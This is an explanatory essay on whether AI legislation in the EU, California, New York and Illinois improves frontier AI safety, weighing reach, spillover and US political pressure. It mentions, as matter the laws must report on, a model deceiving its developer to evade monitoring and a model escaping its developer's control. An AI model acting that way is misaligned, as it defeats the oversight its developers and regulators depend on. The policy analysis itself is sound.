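# Whether one country's AI legislation changes AI safety outcomes

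## What the question asks, and which laws are in force

Each AI law is made by one country or by one state within a country, but the few companies that build the most capable systems sell to customers nearly everywhere. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of AI rules, notes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and ability to raise money needed for further progress. The harms can cross borders as easily as the products do. A model from a San Francisco company could help someone in one country break into a hospital's computers in another, where the parliament may have no power over the company.

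Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws about AI developers and their models. People disagree about whether such a law makes AI safer. Some think one jurisdiction can raise standards worldwide. Others think a law changes little unless it comes from where the developers are based, or that a country regulating alone mostly helps its less careful rivals.

### Requirements, conduct and outcomes

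A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators instead use the number of floating-point operations, or single calculations, that went into training the model. A law's compute threshold is the number above which its duties apply. This is a rough measure of capability, because a developer may get dangerous capabilities out of less computation. DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, raised this worry. According to CSIS, it probably led New York's legislators to draft a separate test for "distilled" models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. The legislators later dropped that test.

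A safety framework is a developer's published document stating how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if it finds them. A safety outcome is a change in the likelihood or severity of serious harm from AI.

Discussions of AI law often conflate what a law requires, what companies do in response, and whether harm becomes less likely. California, for example, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. One company might respond by building a team to watch for such behaviour, while another might just tell a lawyer to fill in the form if anything comes up. Even a prompt and honest report can prevent harm only if someone who reads it can act before the next incident. The number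 of reports would therefore be some evidence of how companies behave, but little evidence of how likely harm is.

Neither California's legislature nor New York's claimed that publication alone would make anyone safer. In their findings, California's legislators give more transparency as the purpose of the act, and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The statute is copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same finding almost word for word.

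### From statute to outcome

For a statute to change a safety outcome, several things have to happen one after another. They form a chain of five links:

1. Passage: the law passes and stays in force.
2. Reach: it applies, in practice as well as on paper, to the developers whose models could do the harm.
3. Conduct: those developers do something that they would not otherwise have done.
4. Risk: the change in conduct makes serious harm less likely or less severe.
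5. Spread: effects outside the jurisdiction enlarge the gain or reduce it.

Even after a governor signs a state law, a federal law on the same matter can override it, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever that happens. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. According to CSIS, President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt them.

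How far a country's AI law reaches depends on what its government can do to a company that disobeys. A developer with no staff, assets or customers in a country can ignore that country's fines. A developer's home jurisdiction, the country or state where it has its headquarters, staff and main assets, can usually enforce them. A country with a large market also has some leverage, because the company would rather not lose access to it.

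Testing whether a law changed a developer's conduct means comparing that conduct with what the developer would have done without the law. This matters for the laws below because, according to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS likewise finds that the state bills that became law were modest and close to existing industry practice. Developers could therefore comply almost fully while hardly changing their conduct. However, a legal duty may make a voluntary practice harder to abandon once competition puts pressure on developers to drop it. If so, the law's effect will not be visible until a developer wants to stop.

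One jurisdiction's AI law can affect others through market spillover, where a company chooses to apply the law's rules to its products elsewhere, or legislative spillover, where other governments adopt rules modelled on the law. Writers on regulation call these the de facto and de jure "Brussels Effect". Leakage, which works against both, occurs when the rules cause AI development or use to shift from a regulated place or company to a less regulated one.

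A simple product shows why one weak link limits the whole:

reduction in risk = P × S × C × R × M

Here P is the probability that the law passes and survives, S is the share of total risk that comes from developers within its reach, and C is the fraction of the intended change in conduct that the law achieves. R is the proportion by which the full change would cut the risk from those developers, and M is a multiplier for effects elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 0.9, S is 0.7, C is 0.3, R is 0.1 and M is 1. The law then removes about 1.9% of the risk. Making its survival certain raises the figure only to 2.1%, whereas doubling its effect on conduct raises it to 3.8%. If the required measures do nothing about the danger, R is zero and the law removes no risk, even if other countries copy the measures.

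The product is crude in at least two ways. Leakage can raise total risk if enough work moves to careless developers, and M then has to be negative. The terms also depend on each other, because a legislator who asks for stronger measures to reduce risk may well fail to get the bill passed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, came back with the much lighter SB 53, which passed.

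### The four laws

Only two of the four main laws, the EU's and California's, apply by December 2026. The other two take effect, at least in part, on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who it covers | Compute threshold (operations) | Core duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the strictest | Basic: technical documentation, copyright policy. Strictest: also model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
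| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 10²⁶ | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 10²⁶ | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
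| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the same revenue line | 10²⁶ | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. The lower tier's threshold comes from European Commission guidance and covers a wide class of models. The upper tier's threshold is in the Act itself. The law presumes that models above it pose "systemic risk", and the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. The Act describes the upper tier's duties only broadly. The details are in the Code of Practice, which developers may sign and follow to show that they comply. Most of the leading Western developers have signed it. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company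 is. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and under it one death is enough to make an incident serious.

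The states mainly require a large developer to have a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks from the company's own internal use of a model. The legislatures left the content to the company. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject and then to comply with its own description, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The company can therefore keep these duties light by writing an undemanding framework. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

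New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and large developers will pay its costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help it review the developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. None of these bodies has yet had a case to handle under the act.

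Illinois requires an annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the significant step beyond the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* also gives January 1, 2027 as the date the act takes effect. That date is right for the act as a whole, but the enacted text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays both the framework duty and the audits until January 1, 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and how good its internal controls are. Because the audit checks conduct, a company could get a clean report even if its models are dangerous in ways its framework does not cover.

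The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and 0.005% for one that brings in $20 billion. The EU's 3% ceiling would allow a $600 million fine for the larger developer. Fines for separate violations could add up, and a lawsuit from a state's Attorney General does damage beyond the fine. Still, if these companies are motivated by money, the state fines are a weak threat. The penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

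It is hard to say how many companies the state laws cover, because only the developer knows a model's exact training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On that count, the EU's strictest tier covers all of the roughly eighteen models, and the state laws cover two companies. The count is very probably too low, since The Paypers lists Anthropic with OpenAI among the developers that must register in New York, and none of the three models is Anthropic's. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

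The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, only executive action. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release. CSIS stresses that the framework is voluntary. The same month, the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens, which shows that it can act on a frontier developer when it wants to. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* quotes Hochul complaining in September that the Trump administration "continues to ignore the issue of AI safety", though she is a political opponent with her own law to promote. The United Kingdom hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023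 but has no frontier AI law either, and its promised bill has stalled.

### Why state laws count as evidence

As a US state, California cannot control exports or make treaties, and Congress can overrule it. But it is the home jurisdiction of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which gives it more direct power over frontier developers than most national governments have. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety, and reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. If a single jurisdiction can change what developers do, California is one of the most likely places to see it. The law has applied since January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), so there is close to a year of conduct to examine.

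None of those four companies has its headquarters in New York or Illinois, so both states' laws reach them mainly because they do business there. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and National Law Review notes that headquarters location alone does not determine who is covered. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from supporters of a law they hope will become a national standard. But even if the true share were half that, a company that left these states to avoid a reporting duty would lose many customers.

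California, where the developers are based, and New York and Illinois, where they mostly just sell, have laws with nearly the same text. This makes for a useful comparison, but the timing of other laws complicates it. The EU's power to fine began in August 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws begin to apply in January 2027, so a developer that changes its practices in 2027 could be responding to any of them. Official incident data will also come slowly. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due from January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

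## The case that one country's law can raise safety worldwide

People who think one jurisdiction can make AI safer everywhere usually start with how EU law has affected other products. The EU's chemicals regulation changed what companies sold far outside Europe, and many websites gave American visitors privacy rights that only Europeans could demand by law. No treaty required these changes. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for this influence in a 2012 article and wrote a book about it in 2020. In a passage quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, she writes that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn the EU's standard into the global one.

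If this holds for frontier AI, a law passed in one place also reduces risk in countries that have passed no such law. The multiplier M in the product above would then be well over 1.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford does not claim that every strict law spreads. Her account has five conditions:

1. Market size: the jurisdiction has so many customers that companies would rather comply than leave.
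2. Regulatory capacity: its officials know enough to write workable rules and have the power to punish companies that break them.
3. Strict rules: the law asks for more than other countries' laws do, in at least some respect. Otherwise companies could meet it without changing anything.
4. A target that cannot easily leave: a rule about products sold to consumers applies where the consumers live, and hardly anyone will emigrate to get a better chatbot. Money is different, since a hedge fund can move its assets to another country in response to a new rule.
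5. A product that is costly to split: the company cannot cheaply make one version for the jurisdiction and another for everyone else.

The first four mostly determine whether a company obeys the law in the place that passed it, and the fifth largely determines whether people elsewhere benefit.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of these conditions, some of which they widened, to the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. Besides market size, they asked whether a few multinational companies dominate the industry, because a company that sells in only one region cannot spread a rule to other regions. They say this is why EU chemicals rules spread and EU metals rules did not. They also asked whether customers abroad would still want a product built to EU rules.

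They found most of the conditions favourable in the case of AI. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at about 20% based on spending on AI, about 22% based on its share of the software market and 15% based on its share of world GDP. They concluded that the share was unlikely to be below 15%, although their closing summary gives a looser range of 5 to 20%. They also expected EU rules to be stricter than American ones.

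Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about enforcement. The European Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people for the AI Act. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also allows large fines, yet a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many big technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. The GDPR seems to have spread anyway. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. That figure comes from a Princeton student's thesis, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rule can spread abroad even when enforcement is patchy.

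They expected market spillover to be strongest for medical devices, because manufacturers already tend to make one device that satisfies both EU and American rules, and changing a device can mean repeating expensive safety studies. They thought spillover was plausible for software that hires and manages workers, and somewhat less so for legal software and for systems that identify people from their faces or bodies. They expected little spillover where the market is local, as with credit scoring or AI for police and border guards. They also expected little from outright bans, because a company can obey a ban by not selling the product in Europe.

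Their prediction for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, was "likely for some". It depended on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act covered such models, and whether compliance required changes early in development. They wrote this in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when the Commission's draft had no rules for these models. The final Act does have them, so at least one of those conditions has been met. But most of their confident predictions concern the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed, so nobody can test those predictions yet.

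### The company's choice

In Siegmann and Anderljung's model, a company facing a new law must decide whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell one version of its product or two. The following simplified version uses invented numbers for illustration.

Let R be the company's profit from the regulated market before compliance costs, and c the cost of complying there. Let w be the extra cost of complying everywhere, which includes additional staff and any sales lost abroad to rivals that do not comply. Let d be the cost of keeping a separate version, which includes maintaining two products and checking which country each customer is in. Then:

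- the company stays if R > c + min(w, d)
- having stayed, it applies the rule worldwide if w < d

| R | c | w | d | Profit with one version (R − c − w) | Profit with two versions (R − c − d) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 85 | 70 | Stays, applies the rule worldwide |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 85 | 87 | Stays, keeps two versions |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 65 | 70 | Stays, keeps two versions |

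The first two rows describe the same law in the same market, and the company obeys it in both. Only d differs, and that difference determines whether people in other countries get the safer product. The second test does not include R, so a large market can keep a company from leaving without making it follow the rule in other countries.

The third row shows the effect of a larger market abroad. Suppose the company's business abroad grows fivefold. Many of the costs in w rise with the number of customers, so w might go from 5 to 25, while the cost of maintaining a second version hardly changes. The company then splits its product. A jurisdiction's share of the world market therefore matters as well as the absolute size of its own market.

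The value of w could also be negative. If customers abroad see compliance as a sign of quality, the company gains by complying everywhere, no matter how cheap a second version would be. The EU's CE safety mark works somewhat like this in Australia and New Zealand.

The model leaves out some options. A company can stay and break the law, or launch its products elsewhere first and bring them to the regulated market later, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought some companies would do.

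### Which duties are hard to split

The model's main lesson for legislators is that d depends on the stage of development at which a duty applies. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change near the start "early forking". If a law affects how a developer trains an AI model, making a separate version requires a second training run. They cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and report that the computation used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months. A law requiring developers to remove certain data on pathogens before training would therefore probably change the model for everyone.

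Testing is also hard to split by country, because once a developer has tested whether its model can help someone build a weapon, it has the result for every country where it sells that model. The developer may also find the result hard to ignore. If it discovers a fault because of EU rules and fixes it only in Europe, an American court could later ask why it left American customers exposed. Siegmann and Anderljung add, as speculation, that this legal risk could lead some companies to separate their European products and risk teams so that a finding in Europe would not apply elsewhere.

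Developers can much more easily limit their compliance to one country when a law regulates a model's release. They can withhold the model from that country or turn on a filter only for users there. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit its driver-assistance features in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice that users are talking to a chatbot is a line of text, which a website can show only to European visitors.

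People in any country can read the same published safety report. For example, a government with no AI law of its own could use a report that California required when deciding whether to let its hospitals buy a model.

On this reasoning, much of what the EU and the three American states require of frontier developers should spread well, since most of it concerns safety frameworks, evaluations and reports. However, a test protects people only if the developer acts on the result, and the developer may easily be able to limit that action to the regulated market even if it can't limit the test. Siegmann and Anderljung left open how far developers could meet EU requirements by filtering a finished model's outputs or by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a little more training for a particular purpose. If those methods are enough, d is low, and people outside the regulated market might get the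 report on a danger without the safeguard against it. A low w can also mean that a duty changes little, since the duties that are least expensive to extend worldwide include those that require a developer to write down what it was already doing.

Companies that comply with a law everywhere may then lobby other governments to adopt the same rule, so that local rivals have to bear the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung found that such lobbying was common for American and Californian rules but had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. They thought it more promising that governments might copy the EU's text because it suits their own aims, and considered this more likely in China or in a state such as California than in the US Congress.

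### Whether a medium-sized country could do it

The best-developed argument that a country with a smaller market than the EU's can still raise safety abroad concerns the United Kingdom. In 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, brought experts together to discuss the frontier AI bill that the UK government was then preparing. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises the discussion.

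They argue that a well-designed domestic law can shape what companies do abroad without Britain claiming power over foreign territory. One route is a "London Effect", a British counterpart to Bradford's "Brussels Effect". Britain would also show what good regulation of frontier models looks like, and other countries could adopt it. They also want the bill to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible. For example, if the EU's AI Office was already satisfied with a model, a British regulator could accept its findings instead of repeating the work. They concede that no state can create a system of mutual assurances alone.

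Because those assurances might fail, Caputo and colleagues propose that the law also cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, so that the government could step in directly in an emergency. They suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to take part.

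This plan is weakest on market size, one of Bradford's conditions. The British economy is roughly a fifth the size of the EU's, so the GDP method would put its share of the AI market at about 3%. If R is 100 for the EU in the model above, it is about 20 for Britain. But c does not shrink in proportion, because evaluating an AI model costs much the same however many people in the country use it. With c at 10 and w at 5, the company still makes a profit of 5 in Britain and stays. If c rises to 16, it leaves Britain, while in the EU it would still make a profit of 79. So a medium-sized country can still impose duties, but only if they cost companies little.

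Relying on foreign assurances helps here because it lowers c, but it also weakens the case for a worldwide effect. To the extent that Britain accepts what another regulator has already required, its own law adds nothing to what the developer does. To change that, British law has to require something more, and the company must find the extra part worth paying for.

Britain does better on capacity, at least in expertise. Caputo and colleagues call its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, the world leader in evaluating them. But capacity, as Bradford uses the term, also includes the power to punish. Caputo and colleagues want the institute to become more independent of ministers and leave open who would regulate. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that the AI Safety Institute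 should be explicitly non-regulatory. It also says that a narrow bill should aim to build regulatory capacity, which suggests that Britain does not yet have enough.

Britain will meet the condition of strict rules only if Parliament passes them, and so far it has not tried. In 2022 the government told existing regulators to regulate uses of AI lightly and set no rules for the underlying models. Roberts (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, warned that the country risked becoming a "reluctant follower" in AI governance. The EU and California have since passed laws, so a British law would have to go beyond both in some respect to change what developers do.

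The last two conditions depend much less on a country's size. British consumers are no more likely than French ones to move abroad to use a chatbot, and a second training run costs the same whichever country's law makes it necessary. A medium-sized country therefore has its best chance with cheap testing and disclosure duties that companies would find costly or pointless to follow in only one country. It would also rely heavily on others following its example, which Bradford's market mechanism does not explain.

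### Spread by joint learning

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks that example and exchange explain the AI Act's influence better than market force does, even for the EU. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem, none knows what works, and none is in charge. Each tries its own rules, watches the others' results and copies selectively. Their rules may converge over time, or remain distinct where circumstances differ.

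Part of his argument is that the GDPR spread through internet platforms, which a few companies run and which are hard to divide by country. He expects AI applications to be easy to divide by country, because developers build them into particular products such as cars, and because customers can swap one model for another. He also doubts that a few large companies will dominate AI, and points to DeepSeek as a sign that scale matters less than people thought.

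This argument is persuasive for applications but less so for frontier models. Few companies can train these models, and one model may support thousands of applications. Even when every application is different, limiting a training duty to one market remains expensive because it requires training a separate model. Crum also argues that AI companies want regulation because it makes customers trust their products. If so, w is lower, which would make Bradford's mechanism more likely to work.

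The rest of Crum's argument, which is about the Act's text, is stronger. Apart from its bans and a few transparency rules, the Act mostly sets out procedures. Developers assess their own risks and document and justify what they do, while other bodies fill in the standards later. Fines become likely only after a long exchange that gives the company chances to respond and correct the problem. Crum thinks this makes the Act hard for other countries to copy whole. Companies, academics and civil society groups also help write the codes of practice for general-purpose models, drawing on what they have learned outside Europe, so ideas from abroad influence the EU too.

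Developers had safety frameworks before California required them, which fits his account fairly well. CSIS describes the emerging agreement as the product of a "complex coevolution", with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts sharing the same core and a possible federal bill drawing on it. It would be hard to say which jurisdiction set the standard.

Much of the case for legislating depends on which mechanism is at work. If rules spread through market force, Britain's 3% is a serious handicap. Under joint learning, a small country can contribute as much as a large one, provided that it tries something new and publishes what happened, and other governments can drop a rule that turns out badly. But while governments can compare within a year or two how many reports companies file, they may wait much longer to find out whether a rule prevents catastrophes, which are rare. Meanwhile, companies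 would be under no market pressure to adopt the better rule.

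## The case that laws outside the developers' home countries change little

Bradford treats a company's response to a foreign law as a business decision about whether to comply or leave the market, and whether to sell one version or two. Sceptics think this overlooks how easily companies can make separate versions of many AI systems for different countries, and how a company's own government may react when they can't. People elsewhere gain little from a European rule if a developer follows it only in its European version. If an American company has to follow the rule in every version, Europe is in effect regulating how it builds its product, and the United States may retaliate.

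### How the AI Act's reach varies by type of system

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the Act was still a proposal, Alex Engler looked at how easily companies can split their systems. Like Siegmann and Anderljung, he expected a clear worldwide effect on AI in medical devices. He expected the same for other manufactured products that the EU already regulates, such as cars. But he didn't expect the EU to write the rules alone, because the draft left the detailed standards to European bodies that work closely with international ones, which gives foreign manufacturers and governments a say.

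For AI that makes decisions about people, Engler distinguished international platforms from local software. LinkedIn's system for recommending job candidates learns from a worldwide network of users, so Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, would find it hard to change the system only in Europe. But a company that builds résumé-screening tools already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so Engler thought it would probably follow the Act fully only in Europe. Elsewhere, it might still keep performance logs, because the logging code is easy to reuse, but skip expensive duties such as human oversight.

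He also expected most websites to tell all their visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, since this is less trouble than singling out Europeans. He was less sure about smartphone apps, which often have national versions already. He thought the benefit of such notices was minor anyway, and concluded that setting a global standard was a poor reason to pass the Act quickly.

Engler's analysis predates the Act's final rules for general-purpose models and doesn't discuss them. By his reasoning, a frontier model is more like LinkedIn than like a résumé tool, because the developer trains it once for all countries. Like the model of how the company chooses, his argument casts more doubt on the spread of safeguards that developers add after training than on the spread of rules about training.

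### The developer's government

Anton Leicht makes the political argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in January 2026 in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A middle power is a country with some economic or diplomatic weight that is not home to the leading frontier developers. Leicht addresses AI safety advocates, the funders, researchers and campaigners who focus on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of them have pushed for laws in the EU and Britain in the hope of influencing American developers.

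Leicht accepts more of Bradford's mechanism than Engler does. He grants that, legally, the AI Act only sets conditions for entering the European market. But he thinks developers can't afford to lose that market and can't feasibly build a wholly separate product for it, so a condition that requires changes in development in effect regulates development abroad. Observers can check this claim by looking at whether developers train and test differently because of European law.

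Leicht argues that developers can quickly enlist the US government against a rule they find too annoying. He considers substantial enforcement of a burdensome rule unrealistic because European governments fear American retaliation. He doesn't expect a new president to change this, because even a Democratic administration would not be eager for Europeans to regulate American AI companies. He adds that this kind of leverage works best while few politicians pay attention to it.

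The previous section's model of the company's choice can include asking Washington for help. Let K be the company's full cost of complying, which is c + min(w, d). Let g be the cost of asking, including any damage to the company's standing in Europe, and let q be the probability that Washington gets the rule dropped. Asking is worthwhile if qK > g, or equivalently if K > g/q.

Suppose that g is 5 and q is 0.5. The company then obeys any rule that costs it up to 10 and fights any that costs more. Without Washington's help, a company making a profit of 100 in Europe would accept a cost of almost 100 before leaving. The new limit depends on how much pressure Europe can withstand and hardly at all on the size of the European market, which matters so much in Bradford's account. If the EU were firm enough to reduce q to 0.1, the limit would rise to 50.

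### Whether American pressure has worked

The first test came in 2025, over the Code of Practice. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments opposing the draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the Mission called the Code "excessively burdensome" in its letter and that the Commission refused to back down. An official in the EU's AI Office then said that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code, according to Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (2025). The Code came out that July, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft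 among the signatories.

The US government tried to stop the Code and failed, but the companies may have had little need of its help. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covers a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text. If they succeeded, the remaining duties may have been too light to be worth fighting. Leicht predicts resistance only to rules that hurt, so the episode is only weak evidence against his prediction.

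A harder test is the dispute over a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which governs the conduct of dominant online platforms. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the act. The next day President Trump said he would "immediately" open an investigation under Section 301, the part of American trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026) reports that Trump promised to have the penalties "entirely reversed" and that a Google spokesperson welcomed his intervention.

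Washington reacted much as Leicht would have predicted, but the EU had imposed the fine anyway, knowing that tariffs might follow. Pressure also seems to have had some effect before cases reach the point of a fine. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies over the previous 18 months and had exposed internal divisions about how firmly to apply the rules. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure keeps the Commission from opening investigations, but outsiders can't easily check this because there is no announcement when an investigation isn't opened.

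The fine on Google is also an imperfect guide to how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Officials can point to European app developers and shoppers who stand to gain from the Digital Markets Act. If the Commission fined an AI developer over a careless risk assessment, it would risk the same tariffs for a benefit that few voters would notice. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but in October it was still reviewing companies' answers about their safety measures.

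The evidence so far suggests that American pressure makes European enforcement slower and more cautious but does not prevent it, which is a weaker claim than Leicht's. Whether the EU would resist that pressure in a dispute over a leading AI model is still a matter of political judgement.

### What European law adds to California's

Leicht concedes that the AI Act's general weaknesses apply least to its rules for general-purpose models, which matter most here. He calls the Code's chapter on safety and security "a very effective implementation tool" for them. His doubt is about what happens once complying with those rules becomes expensive.

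A supporter could reply that the Act's main achievement is transparency, which needs less enforcement. A developer can't take back a risk assessment it has already given the AI Office when a trade dispute begins, and officials can learn from the assessment even if they never fine anyone. Leicht anticipates this reply, but he is unsure how much the EU's transparency rules add to California's SB 53 and thinks it would be extraordinary to claim that the difference justified all the effort.

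Leicht doesn't carry out this comparison, which is partly empirical. The EU's rules go further on paper, with a lower compute threshold and a duty to reduce risks. According to Arab48, the Commission also sent its requests for information to Chinese companies. By CSIS's count, no Chinese model was above California's threshold.

European law also serves as insurance in case Congress overrides California's law. Suppose the two laws produce identical reports with a value of 10, and the chance of an override is 30%. The EU's law then has an expected value of 3, even though it adds nothing while both are in force. The value may be lower, because a federal government that overrides state AI laws would probably press the EU to relax its own rules. Transparency rules also depend partly on enforcement, since a company that expects no penalty can file a vague report or leave out an embarrassing test.

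Some advocates say that the AI Act would have passed without them and that they only improved it. Leicht doubts this, because they played a substantial part in passing it and he thinks their opposition would have mattered. How much of their effort the Act took affects whether working on it was worthwhile for them, but not whether the Act, now that it exists, makes AI safer.

### Whether the effort does harm

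Leicht goes further and argues that trying to regulate American developers from abroad now damages the cause of AI safety. He says advocates in the United States often have to answer the charge that they want to import European ideas of governance. He also thinks they have made it harder to get treaties that would have quietly constrained America, because they announced their plan to use foreign laws and treaties for that purpose.

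American critics do present the AI Act as a foreign burden. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that its compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment and weaken the country's lead over China. But people who object to the Act's costs would do so whatever safety advocates had said. Leicht cites no poll or lost vote to show that the association with Europe has reduced support for safety advocates. *Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that opinion polls suggest Americans support the EU's Act and similar legislation at home. California, New York and Illinois also passed their laws after the EU passed its Act. These laws are modest, so Leicht could answer that stronger ones would have passed if opponents had been unable to call them European. Nobody can observe what would have happened in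 that case, and this part of his argument is mostly political judgement.

Leicht also argues that advocates in middle powers ask their governments to act against the national interest by spending scarce leverage over the United States on a benefit to the whole world. The EU has about 450 million of the world's 8 billion people, so if a European law made everyone equally safer, more than nine in ten of those protected would live elsewhere, while Europe would bear the American tariffs. As another example, he cites advocates who hesitate to support new European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race.

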